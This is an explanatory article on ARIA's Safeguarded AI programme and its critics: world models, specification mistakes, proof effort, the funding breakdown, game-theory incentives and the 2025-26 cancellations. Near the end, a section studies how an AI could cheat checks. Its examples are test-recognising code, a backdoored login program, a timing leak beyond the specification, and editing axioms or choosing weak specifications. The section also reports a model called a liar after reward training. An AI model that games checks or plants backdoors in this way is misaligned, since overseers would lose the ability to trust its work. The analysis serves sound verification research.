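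One of Ammann's own examples shows that a model can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was hardest to model. The engineers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann acknowledged that nobody had certified how inaccurate the approximation could be. Without that bound, the model could not have supported a proof.

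Biology is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed an AI that would verify, for a given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stayed below a set limit. Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this sort would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replied that researchers would not need to simulate a human body to show that a virus cannot infect people. They could pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann granted that it was beyond current capabilities. Even if it worked, it would cover only viruses that infect people, not sequences that code for toxins or crop diseases.

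Omohundro's solution was to take the biology out of the proof. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine cannot make anything else. Engineers could plausibly prove that, because they design the machine. The board would judge whether the listed sequences are safe.

Ammann also narrowed the claim to fields she thought it suited, those with solid science and no dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She did not think the approach suited problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cited closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach was feasible, but cited the urgent need for guarantees on near-future AI to argue that it was important. He admitted that these were often different advocates. Ammann answered that guarantees for software,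 power and water would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. That is a good reason to fund the work, but limiting damage is a much smaller aim than ending the acute risk period.

Later research supports the narrower claim. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design, but describes world models with formal guarantees as "challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents can learn models with a measurable error, which a verifier could use. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because mistakes can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. Dickson's objection still holds for human behaviour, most of biology and society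 at large, but it is weak for machines that engineers designed and whose surroundings they can control.

### Mistakes in the specification

If the model is right, a proof rules out every way a product could break its specification, so any remaining danger comes from what the specification fails to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues had acknowledged that people disagree about what counts as harm, but experts also make mistakes in specifications when everyone agrees on the goal.

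*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from ordinary programming. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required that everything in the result be in both lists and that nothing appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the result should be 2, 3, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets both requirements. The reviewers had missed a third requirement, that everything in both lists be in the result.

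An automated check found the gap by changing correct answers into wrong ones and testing whether the specification rejected them. Such checks need correct answers to start from. Anyone can supply these for two short lists, but nobody has them for a policy that affects millions of people. As Lahiri points out, only the user can say whether a specification is correct, and the users of such a policy would be everyone it affects.

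Ammann replied that a specification need not capture everything people value, because it can list states to avoid instead. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* reports Dalrymple's analogy that people can protect their hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without understanding music. Dalrymple wanted to write many of the rules as boundaries that the AI must not cross, such as the one around a person's body. Such rules would forbid violence and pandemics. They would probably also prevent people from using the system to cure cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary.

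Boundaries avoid a lot of moral philosophy, but they deal badly with persuasion, because people influence each other all the time, mostly without harm. A commenter asked Ammann how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. Another suggested limiting the number of bits that an AI may ever send to people, though nobody knows what number would be safe. Dalrymple's own optimism was limited to finding rules that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* warned that relying on partial rules for decades could be risky.

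Ammann also suggested proving only that the backup controller could always rescue the system, but somebody still has to define which states count as rescued. Her more practical suggestion was to have narrow AI tools look for gaps, and some evidence suggests this helps. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, finds inputs for which several AI-written programs give different outputs and has the user choose the right one. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The tasks were benchmark problems, however, and the tool can't reveal a wrong assumption that all the programs share, because their outputs won't differ.

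If AI also writes the specification, people must again trust the AI. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that formal requirements translated automatically from ordinary language are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof that a system meets a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance.

ARIA largely accepts the objection in its 2026 thesis. As proof scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit carefully. This helps when the specification is short and the product is long, because people have much less to read. It helps less if they cannot tell whether the specification is right. Engineers can check a requirement such as "keep the frequency within these limits" by reading it, but not one such as "harm nobody".

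### The work of proving

Large systems are hard to verify because their parts interact. Twenty on-off switches can be set in about a million ways, and forty in about a trillion. A proof must cover every combination, though it need not check them one by one, and people used to have to find the argument largely by hand. ARIA acknowledges in its 2026 thesis that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size".

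Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that engineers specify what each component needs from its neighbours and what it must do in return, and then prove the components correct one at a time. This is difficult when a component has no precise specification, such as one that recognises pedestrians, so they also pointed to methods for inferring what the rest of the system requires of it.

Verification tools were also improving. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* reports that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But it adds that researchers could check trained agents only in simple environments, and that it was unclear whether this would change within a few years.

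Ammann put more hope in AI that writes proofs. Success rates on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems for automated provers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He thought that modelling and specification, which come earlier, were the hardest parts, and that if only a superhuman AI could solve them, it would come too late. Ammann expected AI to assist with models much as it already assisted programmers. She did not want to automate modelling fully, because an untrustworthy AI could introduce errors. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, so this objection has weakened more than the others. Dickson's distinction has held up better, because a proof still needs a good model and specification, however easy it is to produce.

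Engineers can also save effort by proving safety for only a short period at a time, with the backup controller ready in case the next proof fails. Ammann argued that even such short guarantees are useful. That makes sense for a power grid, but it does not help with harm that appears late and cannot be undone, such as the release of a pathogen.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a study that shows another weakness of checking one step at a time. When AI agents carried out transactions with software tools, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. Runtime monitoring was the only approach in the survey already in production use, and it gave guarantees for only one or a few steps. None of the approaches provided sound and complete checks that worked at large scale, were reliably linked to real-world meaning and left the system useful.

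### Who would wait?

Even if the plan worked, AI companies might not adopt it. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which Dalrymple proofread, warned that the major companies would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. On Dalrymple's timetable, they would agree to invest more in the plan in late 2024 or 2025, or by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. The plan also needed AI close to human ability in every area to help write the world model, so the pause would have come when each company had the most to gain by continuing.

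Dalrymple thought the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be that easy, and doubted that companies would accept the cost even if everything else worked. The reviewer proposed a robot factory as a minimum test and did not expect the method to pass it. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed AI that produces verified software, but thought it would not be competitive as a replacement for generally capable AI.

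Dalrymple and colleagues had argued that guarantees would become cheaper with use. A company has to repeat its safety tests for every new AI, but it can reuse a world model and a specification, because the check is the same whichever AI designed the controller. This is a good argument for later users, but the first user still has to pay for the model while rivals carry on without one.

Governments would also need to trust each other's certificates. Dickson asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann suggested cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. ARIA's 2026 thesis still lists this as an open challenge. It also states that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become "less likely", so the critics were mostly right about adoption.

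Dalrymple conceded much of this in a January 2026 interview, when he said that the science of reliable AI would probably not arrive in time because of economic pressure. The critics, however, doubted that companies would use the science even if it did arrive in time. Dalrymple did not address the objections about models and specifications, so someone who read only the interview could easily conclude that haste was the main obstacle. More time would help with both problems, but it would not by itself make a crowd predictable or settle what counts as harm.

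Some critics objected that the plan had no working example. Hatfield-Dodds called the approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. A reviewer of *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* complained that not even a toy version based on the video game Super Mario had appeared after two years, and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending such plans to policymakers. A commenter on Ammann's post thought "vaporware" was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and ARIA and others were already funding projects that could serve as tests.

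## 2024 and 2025: what the programme funded and what it produced

ARIA had already set out to build the working example that critics wanted. In the thesis that launched Safeguarded AI in February 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI under mathematical guarantees could do a job better and more robustly than existing methods in at least one narrow field. Full deployment in that field had to be worth billions of pounds. ARIA hoped that such a success would persuade researchers, companies and governments to deploy powerful AI only through a gatekeeper.

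Dalrymple built the programme around three claims that he wanted to disprove, one for each technical area (TA) in the original numbering:

- **TA1, tools:** nobody can write a formal specification of real-world safety.
- **TA2, machine learning:** training AI that provably meets such a specification would cost too much to be competitive.
- **TA3, applications:** even if such AI existed, businesses would use ordinary AI instead.

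A simulation would disprove the TA2 claim if a certified controller beat uncertified ones on both performance and resilience. Disproving the TA3 claim was harder because an organisation had to use a certified system in its real operations. ARIA called this a stretch goal for 2028 when it invited proposals for applications in August 2024.

### Why the guarantees had to make money

An appendix to the thesis contains the numbers behind Dalrymple's game-theory model of cooperation between rivals. Two players each develop AI either with guarantees or in the ordinary way. A player scores 1 for winning the race with ordinary AI that causes no accident. If there is an accident, both score 0. He assumed that:

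- ordinary AI causes an accident with a probability of 50%, and guaranteed AI with a probability of 0.6%
- a player with guarantees has a 5% chance of beating a rival without them
- a player who loses to ordinary AI scores 0.1 if there is no accident
- guaranteed AI delivers about 17% of the economic value of ordinary AI for ten years, after which the restriction ends

Later income counts for less, at a discount of 5.33% a year, so the ten lean years leave guaranteed AI with 66% of the full value. The average scores are:

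| | Rival uses guarantees | Rival uses ordinary AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Player uses guarantees** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player uses ordinary AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players use ordinary AI, for example, an accident happens half the time and both score 0. Otherwise, each player is equally likely to score 1 or 0.1, which averages 0.55. Each player's expected score is therefore half of 0.55, or about 0.28.

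Each player does best to match its rival, whether the rival is using guarantees or racing. Neither therefore gains by breaking an agreement to use guarantees. A successful demonstration could make such an agreement stable without giving either of two rivals who are already racing a reason to stop first.

The result also depends heavily on the 50% chance, which Dalrymple chose as the "minimally confident" figure rather than from evidence about accidents. If the players put the chance below about 34% and nothing else changes, each gains by breaking the agreement. With a discount rate of 1%, which Dalrymple also tried, that threshold drops to about 9%. A certified power grid could show rivals that guarantees are affordable, but it would not show them how dangerous ordinary AI is.

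### How ARIA divided the £59 million

The thesis contains no budget, but ARIA announced most of the amounts when it called for proposals. The figure for research on social and political questions comes from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice about the call for that research.

| Area (original numbering) | Work | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Mathematical theory, two phases | £5.4m | ARIA, April 2024 |
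| TA1 | Software and user interfaces | £14.2m | ARIA, February 2025 |
| TA1 | Social and political questions | £3.4m | Innovate UK Business Connect |
| TA2 | One machine-learning organisation | £18m | ARIA, June 2025 |
| TA3 | Applications, first phase | £5.4m | ARIA, August 2024 |
| TA3 | Applications, second phase | £8.4m | ARIA, August 2024 |

These plans add up to £54.8 million. The other £4.2 million presumably covered smaller grants and calls still to come.

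ARIA set aside the machine-learning money for a single UK non-profit with strong security and a board committed to serving humanity. Companies and universities could help create the non-profit but could not run the work, and the non-profit had to find at least £3.6 million from other sources. ARIA wanted its methods kept secret because a technique that makes AI meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. But the tools had to be open source, so that rival countries could use them to check each other's certificates.

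Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, joined as scientific director in August 2024. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), he was to advise on the whole programme and focus particularly on machine learning and applications. ARIA later cancelled the machine learning work and redirected the applications work.

The programme started in mid-2024 and was due to end in December 2027. Under ARIA's June 2025 schedule, the theory teams would hand over a full definition of their mathematical language in September 2026, and programmers would finish turning it into software in August or September 2027. The application teams would deliver products or real pilots by the end of that year. They could try earlier prototypes but would have had only about four months with the finished software, and any delay in the theory would have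 shortened that further.

### One language for many models

ARIA began with theory because most of the thesis depended on progress there. It asked for a way to write down world models, safety specifications, neural network controllers and proof certificates so that a computer could handle them together. A specification refers to events in the world model, and a certificate is about a controller acting in that model. If each had its own language, someone would have to translate between them, and a mistake in translation could make a correct proof useless.

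Different professions also describe the world differently. Electrical engineers use differential equations, which describe continuous change. Someone who studies a business process may prefer a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as events happen. Many epidemic models are Markov processes, where the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. In the thesis's example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. A proof that hospitals will keep their electricity during an epidemic would need to cover both the epidemic and the grid.

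Dalrymple did not want to solve this by choosing one kind of model and making everyone use it. He wanted a common framework in which people could define their own kinds of model and combine them. ARIA's call listed more than twenty kinds that it hoped the framework would include, and three ways of joining them:

- A system can switch between modes, as a generator does when it starts or stops.
- Two systems can run side by side and agree at their boundary, like regional grids that share a cable.
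- The output of one model can feed into another, as a weather forecast feeds into an estimate of electricity demand.

The language also had to let engineers update one part of a model and the affected part of its certificate without proving everything again, for example when a drug company opens a new warehouse. ARIA wanted the language to handle neural networks with 100 million parameters and to let proofs use the networks' internal structure. Networks of that size are much smaller than frontier models, but only the controller needed a certificate.

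ARIA compared its best hope to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to the database language SQL. Codd described data as tables with a few rules for combining them, so programmers could ask for data without knowing how the computer stored it. The comparison is ambitious, but Codd's model was powerful partly because it was simple, and ARIA's teams started from a long list of things to include. In general, the more a language can express, the fewer questions about it a computer can settle automatically, so a language that could express every kind of model might be a poor one for finding proofs.

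ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 awards for theory, but its list of funded projects has 22. If they shared the whole first-year budget of £3.5 million, they would average about £160,000 each. Many of the teams use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. A lead author was to merge the results into one definition about as long as a doctoral dissertation. In its second thesis, from May 2026, ARIA still described this definition as a goal.

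### Certificates for recovery

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a theory project on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average from one step to the next. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events, with terms such as "always" and "eventually". Together they can handle requirements about recovery, such as "whenever the frequency strays, it comes back", which a certificate that only shows a system stays out of a danger zone does not cover.

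The toy electricity grid shows how such a certificate can work. Its deviation a second later is x′ = 0.5x + w, where the disturbance w averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.001 Hz. Suppose the deviation must always return to within 0.05 Hz of the target, and take x² as the score:

- The expected score a second later is 0.25x² + 0.000001, so the score falls on average by 0.75x² − 0.000001.
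- Outside the 0.05 Hz band, x² is more than 0.0025, so the average fall is at least 0.001874 a second.
- The score can never be negative, so it cannot go on falling at that rate indefinitely. The average time to return is at most the starting score divided by the rate.

A deviation of 0.2 Hz gives a starting score of 0.04. Dividing that by 0.001874 gives about 21.3, so the grid returns within 22 seconds on average.

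The danger-zone certificate for the same grid expired after about 69 hours. This one has no time limit, because the argument starts again whenever the frequency leaves the band. However, it would allow the deviation to pass 0.5 Hz and cause damage before the frequency returned to the band. Engineers would want both certificates, which is a good reason to have one language that can express them. For a real grid, with thousands of variables, the hard part is finding a suitable score, and ARIA hoped to have AI search for it.

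### Proofs that fit together

In an appendix to his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asks whether mathematicians can build a safety proof for a whole system from safety proofs of its components. Engineers who prove a national grid safe region by region, for example, still have to combine the proofs. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK and Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher, lead two closely related projects on theories for doing this. Dalrymple drew on Myers's draft book about combining models when he wrote the thesis.

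Two copies of the toy grid show why this is difficult. Leave out the random disturbances, and let x and y be the deviations in two regions. Alone, each region halves its deviation every second. Now suppose a cable passes on a fraction c of each region's deviation to the other:

x′ = 0.5x + cy

y′ = 0.5y + cx

Adding the equations gives x′ + y′ = (0.5 + c)(x + y). If c is 0.3, the combined deviation shrinks by a fifth every second, but if c is 0.6, it grows by a tenth. Two regions that both start 0.01 Hz too high would then be more than 0.5 Hz too high after 42 seconds, even though each had a valid proof that it was stable by itself.

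The proofs could not be combined because neither included the neighbouring region's influence. If each proof specified how much outside influence its region could tolerate, the checker could compare that limit with the strength of the cable. In this example, the combined system is stable only if c is below 0.5. A general theory has to establish what each component's proof must specify about its connections, for many kinds of system, not just two simple equations.

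Myers and Capucci work with double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. One kind can represent connections between components, and the other can represent comparisons between systems, for instance that a simple model allows everything a detailed one can do. The two kinds must be compatible, so that an engineer can simplify the components before connecting them and still have a valid simplification of the whole. This could make large proofs much more manageable, but engineers would still have to measure the true value of c.

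This work addresses one of the critics' main objections, that the parts of a large system interact in too many ways to verify. It does less to answer Andrew Dickson's objection, because a theorem about combining models cannot show that any of them is accurate.

### Medicines and electricity

ARIA planned to fund about ten application teams for 12 to 15 months to find out what customers needed, collect data, write models by hand and prepare test problems of increasing difficulty. It preferred fields where the science was settled and the difficulty came from the number of components. A smaller group of teams would then use the programme's tools to build products.

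SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) worked on the supply of medicines. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, run the start-up HASH. ARIA reports that they interviewed more than 80 people in biopharmaceutical supply chains. They built a library of supply-chain processes with mathematical models of them, and used the research to identify and validate the most promising uses of Safeguarded AI. They are now working with industrial partners on systems that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

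That is a good result for a first phase. Interviews can show which decisions cause trouble and which guarantees a company would pay for, and mathematicians could easily guess wrong about both. But ARIA reports no certificate for a working supply chain and no comparison with existing planning methods, so the project has not yet tested whether guaranteed AI works better than those methods.

The energy project, SAGEflex, dealt with electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* forecasts that Britain will connect millions of these over the next decade. These devices could help balance the grid as much as several large power plants by changing when they use power, but there are too many for a central computer to direct in the traditional way. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* lists the leaders as Professor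 Morstyn, who works on power systems, and Professor Jakob Foerster, who works on AI.

Their approach starts from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many programs learn by trial and error to act together. The Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes this as scalable but says the lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting it. As with the two linked regions, a proof about each device would not be enough, because the danger comes from what the devices do together. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight and 1,000 cars each start drawing 7 kilowatts, the local network suddenly has to supply 7 megawatts, even though every charger is working correctly.

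SAGEflex ran from February 2025 to May 2026. Its problem is a fair test of the original plan because the physics is well understood and operators already have other methods to compare with. Trained programs that rarely overload a simulated network would be useful, but they would not provide the proven limit on failures that ARIA wanted.

ARIA had also named clinical trials as a possible application. On its current programme page, ARIA still describes demonstrations in energy, supply chains and clinical trial design as future work.

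### What closed and what stayed on paper

ARIA lists 15 of the 22 theory projects as active, including those of Giacobbe, Myers and Capucci, and these seven as closed:

- Ohad Kammar (University of Edinburgh), on a core representation for Safeguarded AI
- Fabio Zanasi (University College London), on diagrams of random processes
- Vanessa Kosoy (Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience), on AI safety based on learning theory
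- Nobuko Yoshida (University of Oxford), on rules for communication between autonomous processes
- Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs (Glasgow Lab for AI Verification), on programming with category theory
- Alexandra Silva (University College London and Cornell University), on automated reasoning about distributed systems that use randomness
- Stefano Gogioso (Hashberg Ltd), on faster calculations for verifying neural networks

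ARIA's first round of theory funding ended in September 2025, and it had planned a smaller second round of £1.9 million. This probably explains most of the closures, so a closed project has not necessarily failed.

The machine-learning organisation was never created. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then cancelled the area before awarding the £18 million. This removed the part of the programme that would have trained AI to write world models, search for certificates and produce controllers. It also left the programme's tools without their planned maintainer, since the new organisation was supposed to take over the software after 2027. The existing application projects continued, but ARIA dropped the second phase, in which teams would have turned their models into products.

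At the end of 2025, the complete gatekeeper was therefore still a design. The programme had produced theory, models and a better idea of what customers wanted, but it had no demonstration of the whole method to offer in reply to Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

In 2024, ARIA passed over verified software, which would have been easier to demonstrate. In its call for applications, ARIA described verified software as "highly suitable" for a simplified gatekeeper, because a program's specification already contains most of the world model that a proof needs. ARIA left it out because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and the agency's mission was to change what people thought possible. In 2026, ARIA made cybersecurity the programme's main application.

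## November 2025 to early 2026: the programme changes course

On 28 November 2025, five weeks before The Guardian published its interview with Dalrymple, ARIA announced that Safeguarded AI would no longer fund an organisation to do its machine learning (TA2 in the original numbering). That organisation would have received £18 million, nearly a third of the programme's money.

Dalrymple gave the speed of AI progress as the reason. New models had kept beating his expectations, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had found the same in its tests. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Dalrymple said he was responding to a trend across the last four or five frontier models, not to a single surprising one. METR's results supported him on software, but much of the cancelled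 work concerned physical systems.

### Stopping the machine-learning phase

ARIA opened the call for proposals on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. Close to that deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not turn down every team. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop it, and he quickly agreed. The chief executive answered, "Great, let's do it".

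Dalrymple did not blame the applicants. He expected many of the abilities the grant would have paid for to "come online soon by default", because AI companies would develop them anyway. ARIA had seen this risk in June, when it asked applicants to predict how much general AI progress would contribute to their results. The work was to last from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The AI Security Institute found that some AI abilities were doubling every eight months, a rate that would increase them eightfold in that time. A new organisation that spends its first months hiring people and securing its computers could easily fall behind.

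The grant covered four kinds of work:

- training AI to turn spreadsheets, technical drawings, scientific papers and experts' explanations into formal models
- training AI to reason consistently about the probabilities in those models
- training AI to find limits on the probability of harm, with proof certificates where possible
- finding ways to train controllers that perform well and that a verifier can check, each with a backup

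Dalrymple's argument is strong for writing models and finding proofs, which need much the same skills as programming and mathematics, skills that companies were already paying to improve. ARIA lists two examples in its 2026 thesis: DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a proof-writing model from April 2025, and a *Nature* paper from that November on formal proofs at the level of mathematical olympiads. The argument is weaker for controllers, because AI companies mostly sell large general-purpose models and have less reason to learn how to train small ones that come with certificates. Dalrymple said only that "many" of the abilities would arrive. But ARIA had offered a single grant for the whole agenda, so it could not keep the research on controllers without starting a new call.

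ARIA moved the £18 million to tools (TA1). It had previously planned to spend £23 million on TA1, including theory and research on social questions, so the total could rise to about £41 million.

### Cancelling the second phase of applications

ARIA's other cancellation affected work on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment or processes, such as power grids and supply chains. ARIA (2024) had planned an £8.4 million second phase of applications (then TA3) to follow about a year after the first. Under the June 2025 schedule, ARIA was to choose two to four fields in July 2026, and teams would then build products for them. These teams would have relied on methods from the machine-learning organisation, so the first cancellation had already disrupted the plan for this phase.

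ARIA announced the second decision, the cancellation, between 1 January and 25 March 2026, most likely after the Guardian interview of 4 January. The notice is undated, but it refers to the November announcement as "late last year", and an automated fact-check on the website Longterm Wiki had found it by 25 March. ARIA let existing projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress. Applications would now focus on cybersecurity, for which ARIA opened a call on 20 May.

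### Dangerous AI became openly available

ARIA says two of the programme's premises failed. One concerned dual-use AI, which can do both useful and harmful work. For example, an AI that finds software flaws can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them.

The applications teams were supposed to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. Such a gatekeeper protects few people if anyone can get the same capabilities elsewhere without restriction. According to ARIA, rapid progress had disproved "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available".

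"Openly available" could mean that anyone can use a model through a website, or that anyone can download its weights. A company can restrict a website later, but it cannot recall weights that people have copied. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes the spread of models with downloadable weights and finds no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced ones. That supports ARIA's judgement, though the notice does not name the models ARIA had in mind.

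The premise failed for models that had already been released, but developers could still hold back stronger ones. Later in 2026, Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the United States and China could plausibly agree to reserve the most capable models for vetted organisations. Both countries could keep competing, because each would choose who used the models in its own economy. A gatekeeper would be more useful under this agreement, since people could no longer get the same models without going through it.

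### Agreement between states became less likely

The other premise was that states would agree in time to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Dalrymple said that in all his work from 2022 until 2025, he assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt his method or an equivalent. He told The Cognitive Revolution why he had stopped believing this.

Dalrymple cited a Reuters report from the end of 2025 about a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. He thinks the project's success matters less than whether China's leaders have good reason to expect it. A government that expects to catch up has less to gain from an agreement to slow down. The news may have influenced ARIA's later decisions, but not the cancellation of the machine-learning phase, which came before it.

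Dalrymple also thought that too few people expected a catastrophe. He said countries would find it easy to cooperate if everyone believed that the risk was 50% or more, but the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024. His own game-theory model gives the same result. If the players put the chance of an accident with ordinary AI at 20% instead of 50%, a player who alone breaks the agreement scores about 0.79, against 0.66 for keeping it. If both break it, each scores 0.44. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by breaking the agreement but both would be better off keeping it.

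Dalrymple added that in some cases companies or governments would prefer a race to a world in which everyone, including them, magically slowed down. The 2024 thesis calls this "deadlock", and ARIA thought people saw the choice this way at the time. A successful programme was supposed to change their view by showing that guaranteed AI could arrive sooner and earn more than they expected. By Dalrymple's later account, some companies or governments were still in deadlock.

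If Dalrymple's estimate was right, a government that waited would also have given up most of what AI could do. He estimated that 5% to 12% of gross domestic product comes from tasks that people could specify so tightly that each has a single correct answer. A boxed AI could do only those tasks if people insisted on unique answers to rule out hidden messages. The estimate is a rough answer to the commenter who had asked Ammann how much valuable work would remain possible. In the 2024 model, guaranteed AI had to deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, which is a different measure from Dalrymple's share of gross domestic product.

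Dalrymple still considered the plan technically feasible. He thought a serious "warning shot" could revive interest in an agreement, but considered this unlikely.

### Tools for any AI, and a more resilient society

ARIA originally planned to train specialised AI to use its tools. It now wanted to build better tools for whatever AI became available. In November 2025, Dalrymple extended the tools' scope beyond controllers for physical systems to software, computer hardware, groups of AI agents whose work people can audit, and knowledge that experts have not yet written down formally.

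In its 2026 thesis, ARIA describes a shared database that many AI agents can use at once. The database can require a proof with each new statement and store the statement only if the proof is correct. Suppose one agent has proved that a cable can safely carry 90 megawatts, while another has lowered the cable's limit to 80. Ordinary version-control software would show which lines of text differ, but ARIA wants its database to report that the combined model exceeds the cable's limit, so that an agent can correct the error without a person having to find it.

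ARIA's other new priority was resilience, the ability of a society to withstand attacks and accidents. Resilience was already part of the 2024 thesis, in which guaranteed AI would strengthen society's defences while everyone held back from more dangerous systems. ARIA kept the goal of strengthening defences but gave up on getting everyone to hold back. One advantage of focusing on defences is that a country can protect its own water supply, for example, without anyone else's agreement.

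As an example of protection against pandemics, Dalrymple described a mask factory that an AI designs and runs. Engineers would verify that its robots could make only masks, so nobody would have to worry about them secretly making drones. That specification is much easier to check than one requiring the AI never to harm anyone. But masks only limit a pandemic once it has begun, whereas the original plan was meant to prevent the most dangerous AI from acting freely.

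ARIA chose software for the first demonstrations partly because engineers get results there faster than in physical industries. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a formally verified firewall, a program that controls which data can enter a network.

### Can an AI cheat a proof checker?

Dalrymple also expected AI companies to use ARIA's tools to train their next models. He argued that a proof checker would make reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, much harder. For instance, a model scored on whether its programs pass certain tests may learn to write programs that recognise those tests and return the expected answers.

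A login program shows the strength of the argument and its limit. Suppose the correct password has eight lower-case letters, which allows about 209 billion possibilities, and the AI writes a program that accepts both that password and a secret one. Random tests would almost certainly miss the secret password, as they would miss the bug in the minus-sign program. But the AI cannot prove that its program accepts only the correct password, because that claim is false.

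Now suppose the AI removes the secret password and supplies a valid proof. The program compares each guess with the correct password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. An attacker who can measure these delays can work out the password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. The proof is still correct for every possible guess, but the specification covered only which passwords the program accepts, not how long it takes to answer.

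An AI could also cheat by changing the axioms, which are the statements that the checker accepts without proof. If it can add a false one, it may be able to prove anything. ARIA acknowledges that theorems in its database are guaranteed only "modulo the proof checker and its axioms". An AI that writes the specification can also choose an easy one. Developers therefore have to set the axioms and the specification beforehand and stop the AI from editing them. If they do, a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, as Dalrymple said, but the AI can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

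He soon had doubts about this kind of training. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a January 2026 dialogue between Vals and Dalrymple, discusses how to give AI good values. Dalrymple preferred to have an AI judge a model's behaviour by principles in ordinary language, rather than have programmers write formal rules for the reward. He later told The Cognitive Revolution that companies should stop using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. He said that too much of it had made OpenAI's o3 model "a pathological liar".

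That conflicts with his November 2025 advice, when he thought ARIA's tools could be "invaluable" for training. Engineers can still use proofs to check finished software. They can reject a program that fails the check without using the result to train the model, and a valid proof holds even if a dishonest model wrote it.

### The January interview and the change of course

When Dalrymple told The Guardian in January that "the next best thing" was to control and mitigate the harm, ARIA had already moved £18 million in that direction. He was describing his own programme's choice as well as advising others. To his credit, he acted on his view before he publicised it. But the decision and the warning both came largely from his judgement of the same few models, so they are not independent evidence that time was short.

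His reasons also differed. In November he was optimistic about what companies would develop by themselves, but in January he doubted that the science of reliable AI would keep up with commercial pressure. Both views can be true, because a model may become very good at writing proofs and still be unreliable at work that nobody can check. ARIA had put more money into the tools for producing mathematical guarantees, although the January remark alone might suggest that it had given up on them.

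The science had not fallen far behind Dalrymple's own schedule, but he now thought it was needed much sooner than he had expected. In 2022 he had estimated that his plan would take five to ten years, while the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy expected 30 to 60. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the theory was on track to produce useful tools by the end of 2027. But he thought even that would be too late to prevent the release of extremely dangerous AI, because the method "would need to have been ready now".

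The Tribune reported that Dalrymple believed there may not be enough time to understand or control these systems before they are widely used. That is more pessimistic than what he said about control, which he thought might be possible in time. The difference matters because his programme had just committed more of its money to that possibility.

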